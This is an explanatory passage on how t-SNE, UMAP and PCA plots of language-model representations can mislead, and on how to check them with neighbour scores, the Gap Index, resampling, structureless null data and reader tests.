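A small n_neighbors brings out fine detail but tends to break the plot into many pieces, while a large value shows the broad layout and averages the detail away. McInnes and colleagues demonstrate the risk of small values using points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, so the data has no real groups. With a low n_neighbors, UMAP made the sample's random unevenness look like structure.

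Perplexity plays the same role in t-SNE. Suppose 20 of the sentences are about chess and the perplexity is 50. Each chess sentence has only 19 neighbours in its group, which can't give a perplexity above 19. The program has to widen the curve until sentences on other subjects get a substantial share of the probability, and these then pull the chess group towards them. At a perplexity of 10, the group can appear separately. Since the researcher doesn't know the group sizes beforehand, she should make several plots, for example at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend varying the number of neighbours and leaving settings that only affect the optimisation at their defaults.

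The setting min_dist controls how tightly UMAP packs the dots. The program fits a and b to a target curve that equals 1 up to min_dist and decays exponentially beyond it, so there is almost no benefit in moving dots closer together than min_dist. Low values give dense clumps surrounded by white space, while high values spread the dots out and make individual ones easier to see. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist "an essentially aesthetic parameter". Changing it does not alter the neighbour graph, but a reader may well mistake the extra white space at low values for stronger separation.

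### Where the dots start

Rows in different clusters barely attract each other in t-SNE, and in UMAP they attract each other only if an edge joins them. The forces therefore have little effect on which clusters end up next to each other, and much of the overall layout comes from the starting positions.

McInnes and colleagues argued that UMAP captures more of the large-scale structure than t-SNE. Their observation may well be right, but the difference seems to come from where the dots start. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, which places the dots using eigenvectors of a matrix built from the neighbour graph, whereas the original t-SNE starts from random positions. *Statistical embedding* (2021) reports experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP with random starts kept the large-scale structure as badly as t-SNE, and t-SNE started from PCA did as well as UMAP with an informative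 start. *ActUp* (2023) found that neither method could unroll a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, without the spectral start. In *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020), UMAP gave substantially worse plots from random starts even after tuning.

A sensible default for t-SNE is therefore to use the first two principal components as the starting positions, scaled down so that the dots begin close together. This is worth setting explicitly, because *Statistical embedding* gives random positions as the t-SNE default, while *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* says most implementations use PCA.

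*The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) notes that informative starting positions also make repeated runs look alike. Agreement between those runs is therefore weak evidence that the layout is right. A few extra runs from random positions will show which groups form wherever the dots start.

PCA is also often used to prepare data for t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to 30 principal components to save time and suppress noise. This step can remove the distinction a reader is looking for. In the three-column example from the previous section, keeping two components drops column C, the only one that separates questions from statements, and t-SNE can't recover it afterwards.

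### Placing new points

The researcher can place a new sentence without a formula by holding the old dots still and letting the new dot move under the same forces. This is enough for a few additions.

If she wants a rule she can reuse on new sentences, she can train a parametric version. A neural network f with adjustable weights θ takes the 768 numbers and outputs two coordinates, y_i = f(x_i; θ). The score is the same as before, but each update changes θ instead of moving the dots directly. She can then place a new sentence with one pass through the network. Van der Maaten and Hinton planned a parametric t-SNE in 2008, and *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes a parametric UMAP and a "progressive" UMAP for data that arrive in a stream.

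Parametric versions also let the researcher plot held-out rows, as linear projections do. But the network returns coordinates for any input, including kinds of sentence absent from its training data, so a dot may appear in the middle of a cluster only because every input is given a position. De Bodt and colleagues add that researchers have only recently begun to study systematically how the network affects the plot.

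### When a linear view is better

McInnes and colleagues recommend PCA or another linear method when the axes have to mean something, because UMAP has no equivalent of the weights that relate each PCA axis to the original columns. They also say UMAP may not be the best choice when large-scale structure matters most. In de Bodt and colleagues' comparison, t-SNE preserved near neighbours best, while PCA was among the best at preserving distances overall.

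t-SNE and UMAP can also hide mixtures. In their plots of human genomes, de Bodt and colleagues found that someone with ancestry from two continents could appear inside a single t-SNE or UMAP cluster. PCA would tend to place that person between the groups. A linear view such as PCA is therefore a better starting point for a researcher who wants to know whether some sentences are half question and half statement.

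Very small tables are also risky. McInnes and colleagues advise caution with fewer than about 500 rows, because UMAP's approximations work less well there and its plots can show patterns that are only noise. Lee used only 85 prompts.

### Reading the result

The coordinates mean nothing, because the t-SNE score depends only on distances between dots and rotating or mirroring the plot leaves it unchanged. De Bodt and colleagues suggest removing the tick marks and axis labels such as "t-SNE 1".

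The size of a cluster doesn't show how varied its members are. Doubling all the distances inside an isolated group would double each σ_i and leave the probabilities practically the same. A tight group and a loose one can therefore cover equal areas in the plot.

The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because a wide gap on the page can come from a very small difference in the table. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* points out that adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE result unchanged. In the small example, squared distances of 101 and 104 give the same 0.95 and 0.05 as 1 and 4, although the second row is only 1.5% further away than the first.

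The groups a reader sees in the plot are candidates that need checking. To check one, the researcher can pick a few of its members, look up each member's ten nearest rows in the full 768 dimensions, and see whether those rows also belong to the group. The group should also still appear when she changes the perplexity or the starting positions. De Bodt and colleagues advise running clustering programs on higher-dimensional data rather than on the two coordinates.

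Even a real group may not be the kind a reader expects. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted ten photographs of each of 40 people. Some people's photographs split into two clusters, usually because they had turned their head, changed their expression or put on glasses.

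## Checking the picture against the original space

Looking up the nearest rows for a few dots checks only those dots, but a program can do the same for all 2,000 sentences and count the mistakes. Counting misses some errors, so the researcher also needs to check whether the picture stays similar after small changes to the data, and whether data with no structure would produce a similar picture.

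### False and missing neighbours

The researcher picks a number k, such as 10, and compares each dot's k nearest dots on the page with the k rows nearest to its own row in the table. Neighbours that are close only on the page are called false neighbours, and those that are close only in the table are called missing neighbours.

Two common scores, trustworthiness and continuity, also take into account how bad each mistake is. Let r(i, j) be the rank of row j when all other rows are in order of their distance from row i in the table, so the nearest has rank 1. Let s(i, j) be the corresponding rank on the page. If F_i is the set of i's false neighbours and M_i the set of its missing neighbours, then

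trustworthiness = 1 − c Σ_i Σ_{j∈F_i} (r(i, j) − k)

continuity = 1 − c Σ_i Σ_{j∈M_i} (s(i, j) − k)

where c = 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)). A plot without mistakes scores 1 on both. As long as k is less than half of n, the constant c makes the worst possible score 0.

Suppose five sentences lie on a line in the table, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 3, D at 6.5 and E at 11. The plot leaves the first four in place but moves E to −0.5. With k = 1, c is 1/15. B, C and D keep their nearest neighbours. A's nearest dot is now E, which is its fourth-nearest neighbour in the table, so A adds 4 − 1 = 3 to the trustworthiness sum. E's nearest dot is A, also its fourth-nearest neighbour in the table, so E adds another 3. Trustworthiness is therefore 1 − 6/15 = 0.60.

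B was A's nearest neighbour in the original space but is its second nearest on the page, which adds 1 to the continuity penalty. D was E's nearest neighbour but is now its fourth nearest, which adds 3. Continuity is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73.

These scores are easy to overrate. With 2,000 rows and k = 10, dots at random positions would get a trustworthiness of about 0.5, so 0.7 is a poor result. The average also hides local errors. If 20 of the 2,000 dots have completely wrong neighbours, the score drops by at most 0.01. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) therefore also colours each dot by its own score.

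Both scores use only the order of the neighbours, not their distances. Stress, another common measure, adds up the squared differences between distances in the table and distances on the page over all pairs of points, usually after rescaling the plot.

### Gaps, shapes and absent clusters

A plot can score well on all of these and still show clusters that don't exist. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat sheet and tilted the sheet in three dimensions. PCA reproduced it exactly. t-SNE, at a perplexity of 30, broke it into clumps with gaps between them. Trustworthiness and stress were nearly the same for the two plots, because opening many small gaps changes few neighbours and few long distances.

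Their remedy, the Gap Index, measures the white space between the dots. A program joins the dots into a mesh of triangles that don't overlap, then matches each triangle with the one that the same three rows form in the table. Let a be a triangle's share of the total area on the page and b its share in the table. Its deformation is (a − b) / max(a, b). A triangle with 20% of the area on the page and 5% in the table scores 0.75, which means the plot has stretched it. A negative score means the plot has compressed the triangle. The index is the average of the absolute scores, weighted by max(a, b), so 0 means no distortion.

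Ros and colleagues tested the Gap Index on 5,000 random points inside a 200-dimensional ball. They began with a plot from multidimensional scaling, a method designed to preserve the distances between all points, and gradually shifted the dots around 50 anchor points until holes opened up. The index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, while most other measures hardly changed.

They also plotted the last hidden layer of a small classifier of handwritten digits, which gives 64 numbers per image. The index was 0.81 for t-SNE and 0.63 for MDS. Colouring the triangles by deformation showed that t-SNE had widened the gap between the 4s and the 9s more than most other gaps, so those two clusters are closer in the original space than they look in the plot.

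When language model representations have hundreds of dimensions, distances between points can become so similar that all the triangles in the original space have about the same area. The Gap Index then mostly reflects how dense the points are in the plot. It also doesn't detect a uniform stretch of the whole plot in one direction, because the stretch leaves each triangle's share of the total area unchanged.

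If the rows have labels, the researcher can also check the shapes and arrangement of the classes. In *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026) do this by comparing angles. They take a point in one class and two points in another, measure the cosine of the angle at the first point both in the table and on the page, and square the difference. The index is the average over many such triples. A class that looks wide from its neighbours in the table should therefore still look wide from them on the page.

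In gene measurements from livers, the cancerous samples vary much more than the healthy ones. The t-SNE plot showed the two groups at equal size and scored well on the usual measures of cluster separation, but PCA, which showed the difference, scored better on the angle index. Gunaratne and colleagues also report that the index was the only cluster measure that gave a random scatter the worst score on every dataset. Their favourable examples often include a projection that they trained to minimise the same index, so its top rank is weak evidence. They still regard t-SNE and UMAP as effective for finding clusters.

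Sometimes a class the researcher expected to see is missing from the plot. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, check the neighbour graph before looking at the plot. Their precision score for a row is the share of its edge weight that goes to rows with the same label, and their recall score measures how many of the rows with that label it is connected to.

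If a question's edges have a total weight of 4, and edges to other questions account for 3.2 of that, its precision is 0.8. When half the sentences are questions, chance would give about 0.5. If most questions have high precision and recall but the plot still mixes them with statements, the layout has lost the distinction. If precision is near chance, no layout of that graph is likely to show the distinction. The researcher can then try another perplexity, or use a probe to check whether the table contains it.

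### Why t-SNE can't show the strength of a cluster

The previous section mentioned that t-SNE gives the same result when a constant is added to every squared distance. The reason is a short cancellation. With d_ij for the distance between rows i and j, adding C to every squared distance changes the neighbour probability to

exp(−(d_ij² + C) / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−(d_ik² + C) / 2σ_i²).

Every term in the numerator and denominator contains the same factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²), so the factor cancels and leaves the original probability. This holds for any width σ_i, so a given perplexity also yields the same widths. The later steps use only these probabilities, so the plot can't change either.

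Suppose rows in the same cluster have a squared distance of 1 and rows in different clusters have a squared distance of 4. Adding 96 to both gives 97 and 100. The ratio of the distances falls from 2 to √(100/97), or about 1.015, but the picture stays the same.

The drop in silhouette score from 0.5 to 0.015 measures how much cluster separation has been lost. For each row, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other rows in its cluster and b is the average distance to the rows in the nearest other cluster.

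The researcher can easily build such a table by giving each row an extra column of its own, containing √48 in that row and 0 in all the others. Any two rows then differ by √48 in two columns, which adds 48 + 48 = 96 to their squared distance.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* turns this into a theorem. For any table with clusters and any factor between 0 and 1, another table exists whose average silhouette score is smaller by that factor and whose possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same at every perplexity. ("Possible" means that the forces on the dots balance.)

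A second theorem shows the opposite, that nearly identical tables can give different plots. Adding a huge constant to the squared distances in two unrelated tables makes all the distances in both nearly equal, so the tables are almost alike after rescaling. Each still produces its original t-SNE plot. In the paper's demonstration, changing the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by up to 1% produced strikingly different plots.

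The paper also describes an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor's t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's, although the clusters in its data were much less separated. Each cell's neighbours were in the same order in both tables. Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on that order, so a given plot would get the same scores for either table. To find out how strong the clusters are, the researcher has to look at the distances in all 768 columns.

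A low silhouette score doesn't prove that the groups are unreal, however. Independent noise with variance v in each of m columns adds roughly 2mv to every squared distance, which is close to adding a constant. If topic shows up clearly in 20 columns and the other 748 contain noise, the silhouette score may be tiny even though a classifier can separate the topics. t-SNE can still show the groups in this case because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't affect it. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* notes this benefit and shows that plots of two groups looked much the same whether the data had 250 dimensions or 4,000.

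UMAP doesn't have this exact property, but its plots of the blood cells and the impostor also showed similar clusters, though in different positions. Reducing the table with PCA before running t-SNE removes the exact property too, but tables with very different degrees of separation could still produce similar plots.

### One added point, and outliers that disappear

A single data point can ruin a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, t-SNE showed two clusters for 400 points drawn from two groups in 2,000 dimensions. When one point was added at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared. The PCA plot hardly changed.

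This happens because random points in a high-dimensional space are usually closer to the centre than to each other. If each column has variance 1, two random points in the same group are about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the centre, so the added point is the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. At a perplexity of 30, it receives about half of each point's neighbour probability, according to a rough calculation that ignores the gap between the groups. All the dots then crowd around it.

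This also happened with 5,000 points. Adding one such point affected UMAP's plot less, but adding several could change the shapes of its clusters. In a test on 2,225 BBC news articles, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model, adding 220 central points roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot.

Nobody is likely to attack the researcher's table, but she could cause the same problem by accident, for example by adding the average vector as a reference point. She can check for this by counting how often each row appears among the ten nearest neighbours of other rows. The average count is always ten, so a row with a count of several hundred needs a closer look.

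The opposite happens to distant outliers. t-SNE pulls them in because they keep some attraction to other dots however far away they are. The paper proves that, for large tables, t-SNE can't leave a gap between one dot and the rest of more than about 3.27 times the width of the remaining plot, or 3.27 units if that plot is less than one unit wide. In practice, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the other records. A researcher looking for outliers should therefore sort the rows by their distance to, say, their tenth-nearest neighbour in the table.

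### How much any flat picture can preserve

A better program might avoid some of these faults, but no program can always keep neighbours together and everything else apart. Suppose one sentence has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other, as can easily happen in 768 dimensions. On the page, all six dots would have to lie within some distance r of the central dot and more than r from one another. Each adjacent pair would then form an angle of more than 60° at the centre, and six such angles don't fit into 360°.

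Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) generalise this idea in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They describe a table by its neighbour graph, which records which pairs of rows are neighbours. A picture recovers the graph if, for some distance r, all neighbours are less than r apart in the picture and all other pairs are at least r apart.

Their most general theorem applies to every notion of distance. It is stated in terms of a space's doubling dimension, the smallest whole number d such that 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Covering a disc takes at least seven discs of half the radius, and eight are enough, so the plane has a doubling dimension of 3. For almost all graphs with n > 82 points, any space that recovers the graph has a doubling dimension of at least (log₂ n − 2) / 6.

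This bound grows very slowly. It exceeds 3 only when log₂ n is above 20, so it rules out the plane only for tables of more than 1,048,576 rows. For 2,000 rows, it is 1.5.

The result is far stronger for ordinary Euclidean distance, which is how readers judge a plot. Almost all graphs of n points then need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which rules out the plane from 49 points. A graph of 2,000 points contains 1,999,000 yes-or-no facts, one for each pair of points, but a plot has only 4,000 coordinates to encode them. The proof uses a theorem about polynomials to limit how many different graphs so few coordinates can produce.

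Graphs built from real tables are not typical of "almost all graphs", though. Counting every possible graph equally amounts to tossing a coin for each pair of rows. Each of the 2,000 sentences would then have about 1,000 neighbours, and two neighbours of the same sentence would be no more likely than any other pair to be neighbours. In real tables, rows that are close to the same row are usually fairly close to each other. If the rows lie on a flat sheet, a plot can recover the graph perfectly.

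Snoeck and colleagues also study more realistic graphs, and the limits there are weaker. If every row has exactly 16 neighbours, their general bound rules out the plane only above about 19 million rows, and the strong Euclidean bound no longer applies. For a clustered example, take 2,000 rows in 30 equal groups, where a pair has a 90% chance of being neighbours within a group and a 10% chance across groups. Their formula gives a bound of about 1.6, which again does not exclude the plane. (These figures are arithmetic from their formulas.)

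The theorems rule out a method that works on every table, but they don't show that a particular table of 2,000 sentences is impossible to draw accurately. The researcher has to count the false and missing neighbours to find out how accurate her plot is.

### Running it again, with and without changes

The measures so far apply to a single plot. Running the program again from different random starting positions shows how much the plot depends on where the dots started. To compare two runs, a researcher can shift, rotate, mirror and rescale one plot to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure how far each dot has moved. The researcher can also compare each dot's ten nearest dots in the two runs, which needs no alignment.

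*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* reports up to 1,000 UMAP runs on each of 31 datasets, all with the same settings. How much the dots moved between runs varied greatly by dataset. For one dataset made of circles in three dimensions, even the apparent number of clusters changed. The authors aligned the runs and placed each dot at its median position, which revealed the clusters in the data without anyone having to choose a single run.

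They also drew an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moved between runs. The ellipses distinguish dots that stay in place from dots that move a lot. They have not yet tested whether such displays help readers.

A pattern that appears in every run can still be an artifact. UMAP plots of a sample from a three-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters, were almost identical across runs. They all showed the same denser and sparser patches because UMAP exaggerated the same chance unevenness in the sample each time.

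Changing the data slightly can expose such patches. Adding 1% or 5% random noise before each run and taking the median reduced them and, on average, changed the quality scores little. Larger amounts of noise worsened the neighbour scores but improved several measures of overall layout.

Hasan and colleagues compared three kinds of change to the data. Drawing a new sample from the rows imitates having collected other examples, adding noise to the values imitates measurement error, and duplicating some of the most unusual rows shows how much influence those rows have. The researchers made each change at several strengths, repeated it ten times, and recorded how trustworthiness, continuity and other measures changed.

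On five datasets, t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP, but it was not always stable. Adding 2% noise to data on 6,188 cells from a developing roundworm made the t-SNE paths of different cell types less distinct, and some collapsed towards the centre. In a blood cell dataset, duplicating 2% of the rows, chosen for being unusual, changed the make-up of a large cluster.

PCA was more fragile on the roundworm cells. Duplicating only 1% of the rows left just one of the several visible developmental paths clear. A duplicated row has more weight in the covariance matrix, so duplicating a few extreme rows can turn the axes towards them.

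MDS did better than PCA on most of the measures and changed less when the data was altered. But with the original data, several of the developmental paths were easier to see in the PCA plot. Good scores and stability therefore don't guarantee that people can read what they need from a plot. Checking that requires a test with readers.

The paper sets no general threshold for an acceptable change, and a sensible one depends on the question. For the 2,000 sentences, the researcher could draw 90% of the rows 20 times and check whether the chess sentences stay together each time. She should draw without replacement, because otherwise some rows appear twice and each copy becomes the other's nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.

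### Plotting data with no structure

The researcher can use the same check as for projection pursuit to test whether the method shows clusters in data that has no groups. She generates normal noise with the same size and covariance matrix as her table, then runs every step on it, including any standardising, preliminary PCA and choice of perplexity. If the plot of the noise also shows a dozen clusters, the dozen clusters in her real plot are no evidence of groups.

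Shuffling each column separately is simpler, but it destroys all correlations between columns and leaves a much rounder cloud than a model would produce. Almost any real table would look structured by comparison.

The noise plots also provide a baseline for the scores. A Gap Index of 0.8 means little on its own in 768 dimensions. If the real plot scores 0.8 and 20 noise tables all score between 0.78 and 0.82, the real plot's white space is no more accurate than a noise plot's.

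Passing this test shows only that the table differs from a single normal cloud. A smooth curved surface without clusters also differs from such a cloud, and t-SNE might still split it into islands, as it did with the flat sheet. To check for this, the researcher can compare the distances in the table between rows on opposite sides of a gap with the distances between rows inside the islands. If they are about the same, the plot probably created the gap.

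### Which check catches which error

| Error in the plot | Check that can catch it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated rows side by side | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
| Related rows far apart | Continuity | Trustworthiness |
| Gaps in an even cloud | Gap Index, distances across the gap | Trustworthiness, stress, repeat runs |
| Weak clusters that look strong | Silhouette score in the full space | Trustworthiness, continuity, repeat runs |
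| Clusters with the wrong shape or arrangement | Angle index, stress | Trustworthiness, measures of separation |
| Layout due to the random start | Repeat runs | Any score for a single plot |
| Layout due to a few unusual rows | Resampling, duplicating outliers | Repeat runs |
| One row that attracts all the others | Counting how often each row is a neighbour | Repeat runs |
| Outliers inside a cluster | Distance to the tenth-nearest row | Looking at the t-SNE plot |
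| Islands made from noise | Structureless data of the same size | Repeat runs |

Repeat runs appear so often in the last column because they change only the random numbers. Any error from the method or the sample will recur in every run.

### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

Some researchers think these methods are too unreliable even for exploration. According to *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued this in 2023 with systematic evidence that t-SNE and UMAP plots of single-cell data were highly distorted and often misrepresented both neighbours and clusters. Gunaratne and colleagues cite work by Hyeon Jeon and colleagues, including the 2025 paper *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, on how analysts routinely draw wrong conclusions from the positions and shapes of clusters.

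In 2018 and 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, and separately George Linderman and Stefan Steinerberger, proved that t-SNE separates clusters in the plot if they are round and far enough apart in the original space. These proofs support the defenders of t-SNE. They are also compatible with the limits on preserving neighbours, because a plot can put every chess sentence in the same cluster while scrambling which chess sentences are next to each other.

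These proofs guarantee that strong clusters will show up on the page, but the impostor tables prove that clusters on the page can be weak in the table. The guarantee also requires the condition about distance, which some real datasets don't meet. In 2021, Zhirong Yang and colleagues found such datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. A picture without islands is therefore weak evidence that the data has no groups.

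The best defence of t-SNE and UMAP is that they suggest groups which researchers can then test. A false cluster does little harm if they check it against the original data and drop it, whereas a PCA plot might never have shown them a real one. This is a good argument for using t-SNE and UMAP to explore data, but it doesn't cover the most common use that Cashman and colleagues found in scientific papers, which was to confirm what the researchers already expected. The critics are right about cases where the plot itself is the evidence.

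## Views that a classifier can use and people cannot read

The checks so far compare a plot with the table, without involving a reader. One way to make a plot show a known distinction is to train the projection together with a classifier. For example, a program adjusts both until the classifier can tell questions from statements using only the two coordinates. This procedure doesn't involve a reader either, so it ensures that the classifier can use the plot but not that people can read it.

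### Why accuracy can't pick out the readable view

Suppose a classifier f predicts each sentence's label from its two coordinates z with 99% accuracy. Any invertible 2 × 2 matrix A moves each dot in the plot from z to Az, and its inverse A⁻¹ moves the dot back. A new classifier that applies A⁻¹ and then f to the moved dots computes f(A⁻¹Az) = f(z), so it gives each sentence's labels the same probabilities as f did. Its accuracy is therefore still 99%, and its loss, the score that training reduces, is also unchanged.

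The matrix A can rotate, stretch or slant the plot. Each projection therefore belongs to an infinite family of projections that have the same classification loss but can produce very different plots.

For example, let the horizontal coordinate u be close to +1 for questions and close to −1 for statements, and let the vertical coordinate v be normal noise with standard deviation 1. The plot shows a red column and a blue column with a wide gap. Plotting (v, v + 0.005u) instead, at 100 pixels per unit, puts the red and blue dots on two diagonal lines less than a pixel apart. A person sees a single line, mostly in whichever colour the software drew last. The classifier can still recover u exactly by subtracting the first coordinate from the second and multiplying by 200.

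The argument holds only if the program could have found the new classifier. It could have found a linear probe, whose weights can absorb A⁻¹, or a neural network, whose first layer can do the same. The argument fails for a classifier that looks up the nearest dots, because A changes which dots are nearest. Many programs also penalise large weights, which would discourage a view that needs a factor of 200. But the penalty measures legibility poorly, because enlarging the whole plot lowers the weights, while the picture looks the same once the software has rescaled the axes.

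People judge a plot by which dots are close together, where the gaps are and how dense each part is, and A can change all of these. A researcher who wants a legible view therefore has to measure legibility, or optimise for it, separately. Accuracy on the two coordinates is still useful, because if even a flexible classifier can't recover the label from a dot's position, a person probably can't either.

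### An illustration with a circle and a cross

The gap between what a classifier and a reader can get from a projection can be just as wide when nobody has deliberately distorted it. The following example is invented, and its figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment.

Suppose each text has 40 tokens, so one layer gives a cloud of 40 points per text. In half the texts, the points lie at random positions on a circle of radius 1. In the other half, they lie on a diagonal cross in the same two dimensions, at (t, t) or (t, −t), with t uniform between −a and a. All other dimensions contain noise. The task is to tell whether a text's cloud is a circle or a cross.

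Along either shape axis, the circle has a variance of 1/2 and the cross has a variance of a²/3. Setting these equal gives a = √1.5, or about 1.22. The two shape axes are uncorrelated for both shapes, so circles and crosses have the same covariance matrix and PCA treats them alike.

In a view with one shape axis across the page and one noise axis up it, both kinds of cloud look like a loose scatter of dots, with no visible ring or cross. On the shape axis, however, the points of a cross are spread uniformly between −1.22 and 1.22, while those of a circle stay between −1 and 1. Each point of a cross has a probability of 1 − 1/1.22, or about 18%, of lying outside the circle's range, so a typical cross has seven such points. The probability that all 40 points of a cross stay inside that range is 0.8165⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0003.

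The rule "any point beyond 1 means cross" therefore misses a cross about 3 times in 10,000 and never mistakes a circle for a cross. With equal numbers of each, it is 99.985% accurate. A view with both shape axes would let a person see the ring and the cross immediately, but it could raise the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.015 percentage points. No invertible matrix relates the two views, because the first has lost one shape axis. Even so, training the projection on classification loss would do almost nothing to move it from the first view to the second.

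### Does the fault lie with the view or the reader?

If the researcher draws vertical lines at −1 and 1 and tells readers to look for dots outside them, they should answer "circle or cross?" almost perfectly. By the definition used here, the view would then be legible for that question, but still not for the question "what shape do these points make?"

Whether a view is legible depends on the view, the question and the reader, so a claim that a view is illegible should state what the readers knew. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* cites work by Joshua Lewis and colleagues in which experts were reasonably consistent when they judged the quality of plots, while novices disagreed widely with one another.

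Teaching readers a rule helps only if someone already knows the rule, which here requires having the labels or having seen the shapes. A reader who is exploring the data has no labels and has not seen the shapes, so they would not discover from this view that the points form a ring.

The rule is also fragile. If every coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a circle has between four and five points beyond 1 on average, and the rule misclassifies more than 99% of circles as crosses. The classifier would need a new cut-off, whereas in a view with both shape axes the ring would only look a little fuzzy. If the software stretches each plot to fill its frame, as many programs do by default, circles and crosses end up equally wide, so width no longer distinguishes them.

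It therefore makes sense to test one group of readers who get only the instructions a user of the plot would normally get, and a second group who have learned the rule. If only the second group succeeds, people can use the view to answer one known question, but not to see the general structure of the data.

### How to run a reading test

The researcher begins with a question that has a right answer. She could draw 1,600 of the 2,000 sentences as red and blue dots, add one of the remaining 400 as a grey dot, and ask readers whether the grey dot represents a question or a statement. Readers must not have seen any of those 400 sentences with its label, or they might answer from memory.

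She records the answer and how long it took, because people can read two views equally accurately but take three times as long on one of them. She can also set a time limit. *Characterizing Visualization Perception with Psychological Phenomena* (2025) showed people scatterplots for either three or ten seconds. The study recruited 239 people online and excluded 34 who failed more than one attention check.

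The chance baseline depends on the mix of questions and statements. If there are equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If 70% of the grey dots are questions, someone who always answers "question" scores 70%.

Readers also get better with practice. If the researcher changes the view from round to round and accuracy rises, she can't tell whether the view or the reader improved. She needs a control group that sees a fixed view, and only improvement beyond that group's counts in favour of the new views. The order of tasks can cause a similar problem. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques* had every participant look for nearest clusters before looking for the densest cluster, and acknowledges that the clusters highlighted in the first task may have revealed part of the answer to the second.

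The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference. With 100 answers, pure guessing has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 60 correct answers are only two standard errors above chance. If readers get 60% right with one view and 70% with another, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors with 100 answers per view and about 3 with 400. Answers from the same person also tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.1, 400 answers from 20 people carry about as much information as 138 independent ones.

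This work is still needed despite the results of other researchers' tests. Quadri and Rosen (2021), in *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task*, reviewed research published between 1980 and 2019. They found that most experiments covered a narrow set of tasks, plots and data, and that other researchers had rarely replicated the findings.

To interpret the score, the researcher should compare it with the accuracy of two probes on the same held-out sentences, one trained on all 768 columns and one on the two coordinates. The second probe should be flexible, such as a small neural network, since a straight line can't separate a ring from the dots inside it. These invented scores show how to read the comparison, with chance at 50%:

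| Probe on 768 columns | Probe on two coordinates | Readers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 57% | The representation contains little of the distinction |
| 95% | 60% | 58% | The projection has lost it |
| 95% | 94% | 55% | The projection keeps it, but people can't see it |
| 95% | 94% | 91% | People can read it |

The third row is the only one where the problem lies in the step from projection to reader. The researcher should check that readers understood the question and that the dots were large enough to see before concluding that the view is at fault.

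### Automated measures and human ratings

Testing how well people read a plot takes time, so researchers have looked for formulas that predict how people will judge it. *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (Icke and Rosenberg, 2012) compared ten such formulas with ratings from 20 people who had or were studying for graduate degrees.

The participants rated 40 coloured scatterplots from "very good" to "very bad". The plots came from four datasets: tumours in two classes, wines in three, patches of outdoor photographs in seven and olive oils in nine. Each plot used two of the original measurements as its axes. Icke and Rosenberg deliberately left "good" undefined, and the participants did not know what the data were.

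Four of the measures were the accuracies of classifiers trained on the two coordinates. The best single measure was the accuracy of one of these, a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. It accounted for 55% of the variation in the median ratings (R² = 0.55). The weakest measures were two formulas for class separation, the LDA index (7%) and the C index (3%), and neither had a statistically significant relationship with the ratings.

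Classifier accuracy and human judgment overlapped but were far from interchangeable. The plots showed ordinary measurements, and the overlap could well be smaller for a projection optimised for classifier accuracy.

The invariance argument applies exactly to the LDA index. Its formula is |W| / |W + B|, where W and B are the within-class and between-class scatter of the dots and the bars denote determinants. Transforming the plot by A multiplies both determinants by |A|², which cancels. The two columns and the single diagonal line in the earlier example therefore get the same score. The index's poor result fits the argument, but one index on 40 plots is weak evidence, especially since the C index lacks this invariance and did even worse.

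No measure was best on every dataset. The Dunn index, which compares the gaps between classes with the widths of the classes, accounted for 81% of the variation in ratings on the wine plots but only 13% on the olive oil plots. Icke and Rosenberg suggest that scattered and split classes in the olive oil data may have caused the difference. They then fitted a weighted sum of six measures, which accounted for 86% of the variation over all 40 plots, but seven fitted numbers are a lot for 40 ratings. The sum also gives the decision tree classifier's accuracy a negative weight, although that accuracy on its own agreed moderately well with the ratings. The sum needs to be tested on new datasets before anyone relies on it.

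The second part of the study concerned axes rather than dots. An axis can be a formula in the original columns, and a reader may see clear groups without understanding what separates them. Icke and Rosenberg use "visual interpretability" for how clearly a reader can see the groups and "semantic interpretability" for how well the reader can understand what separates them.

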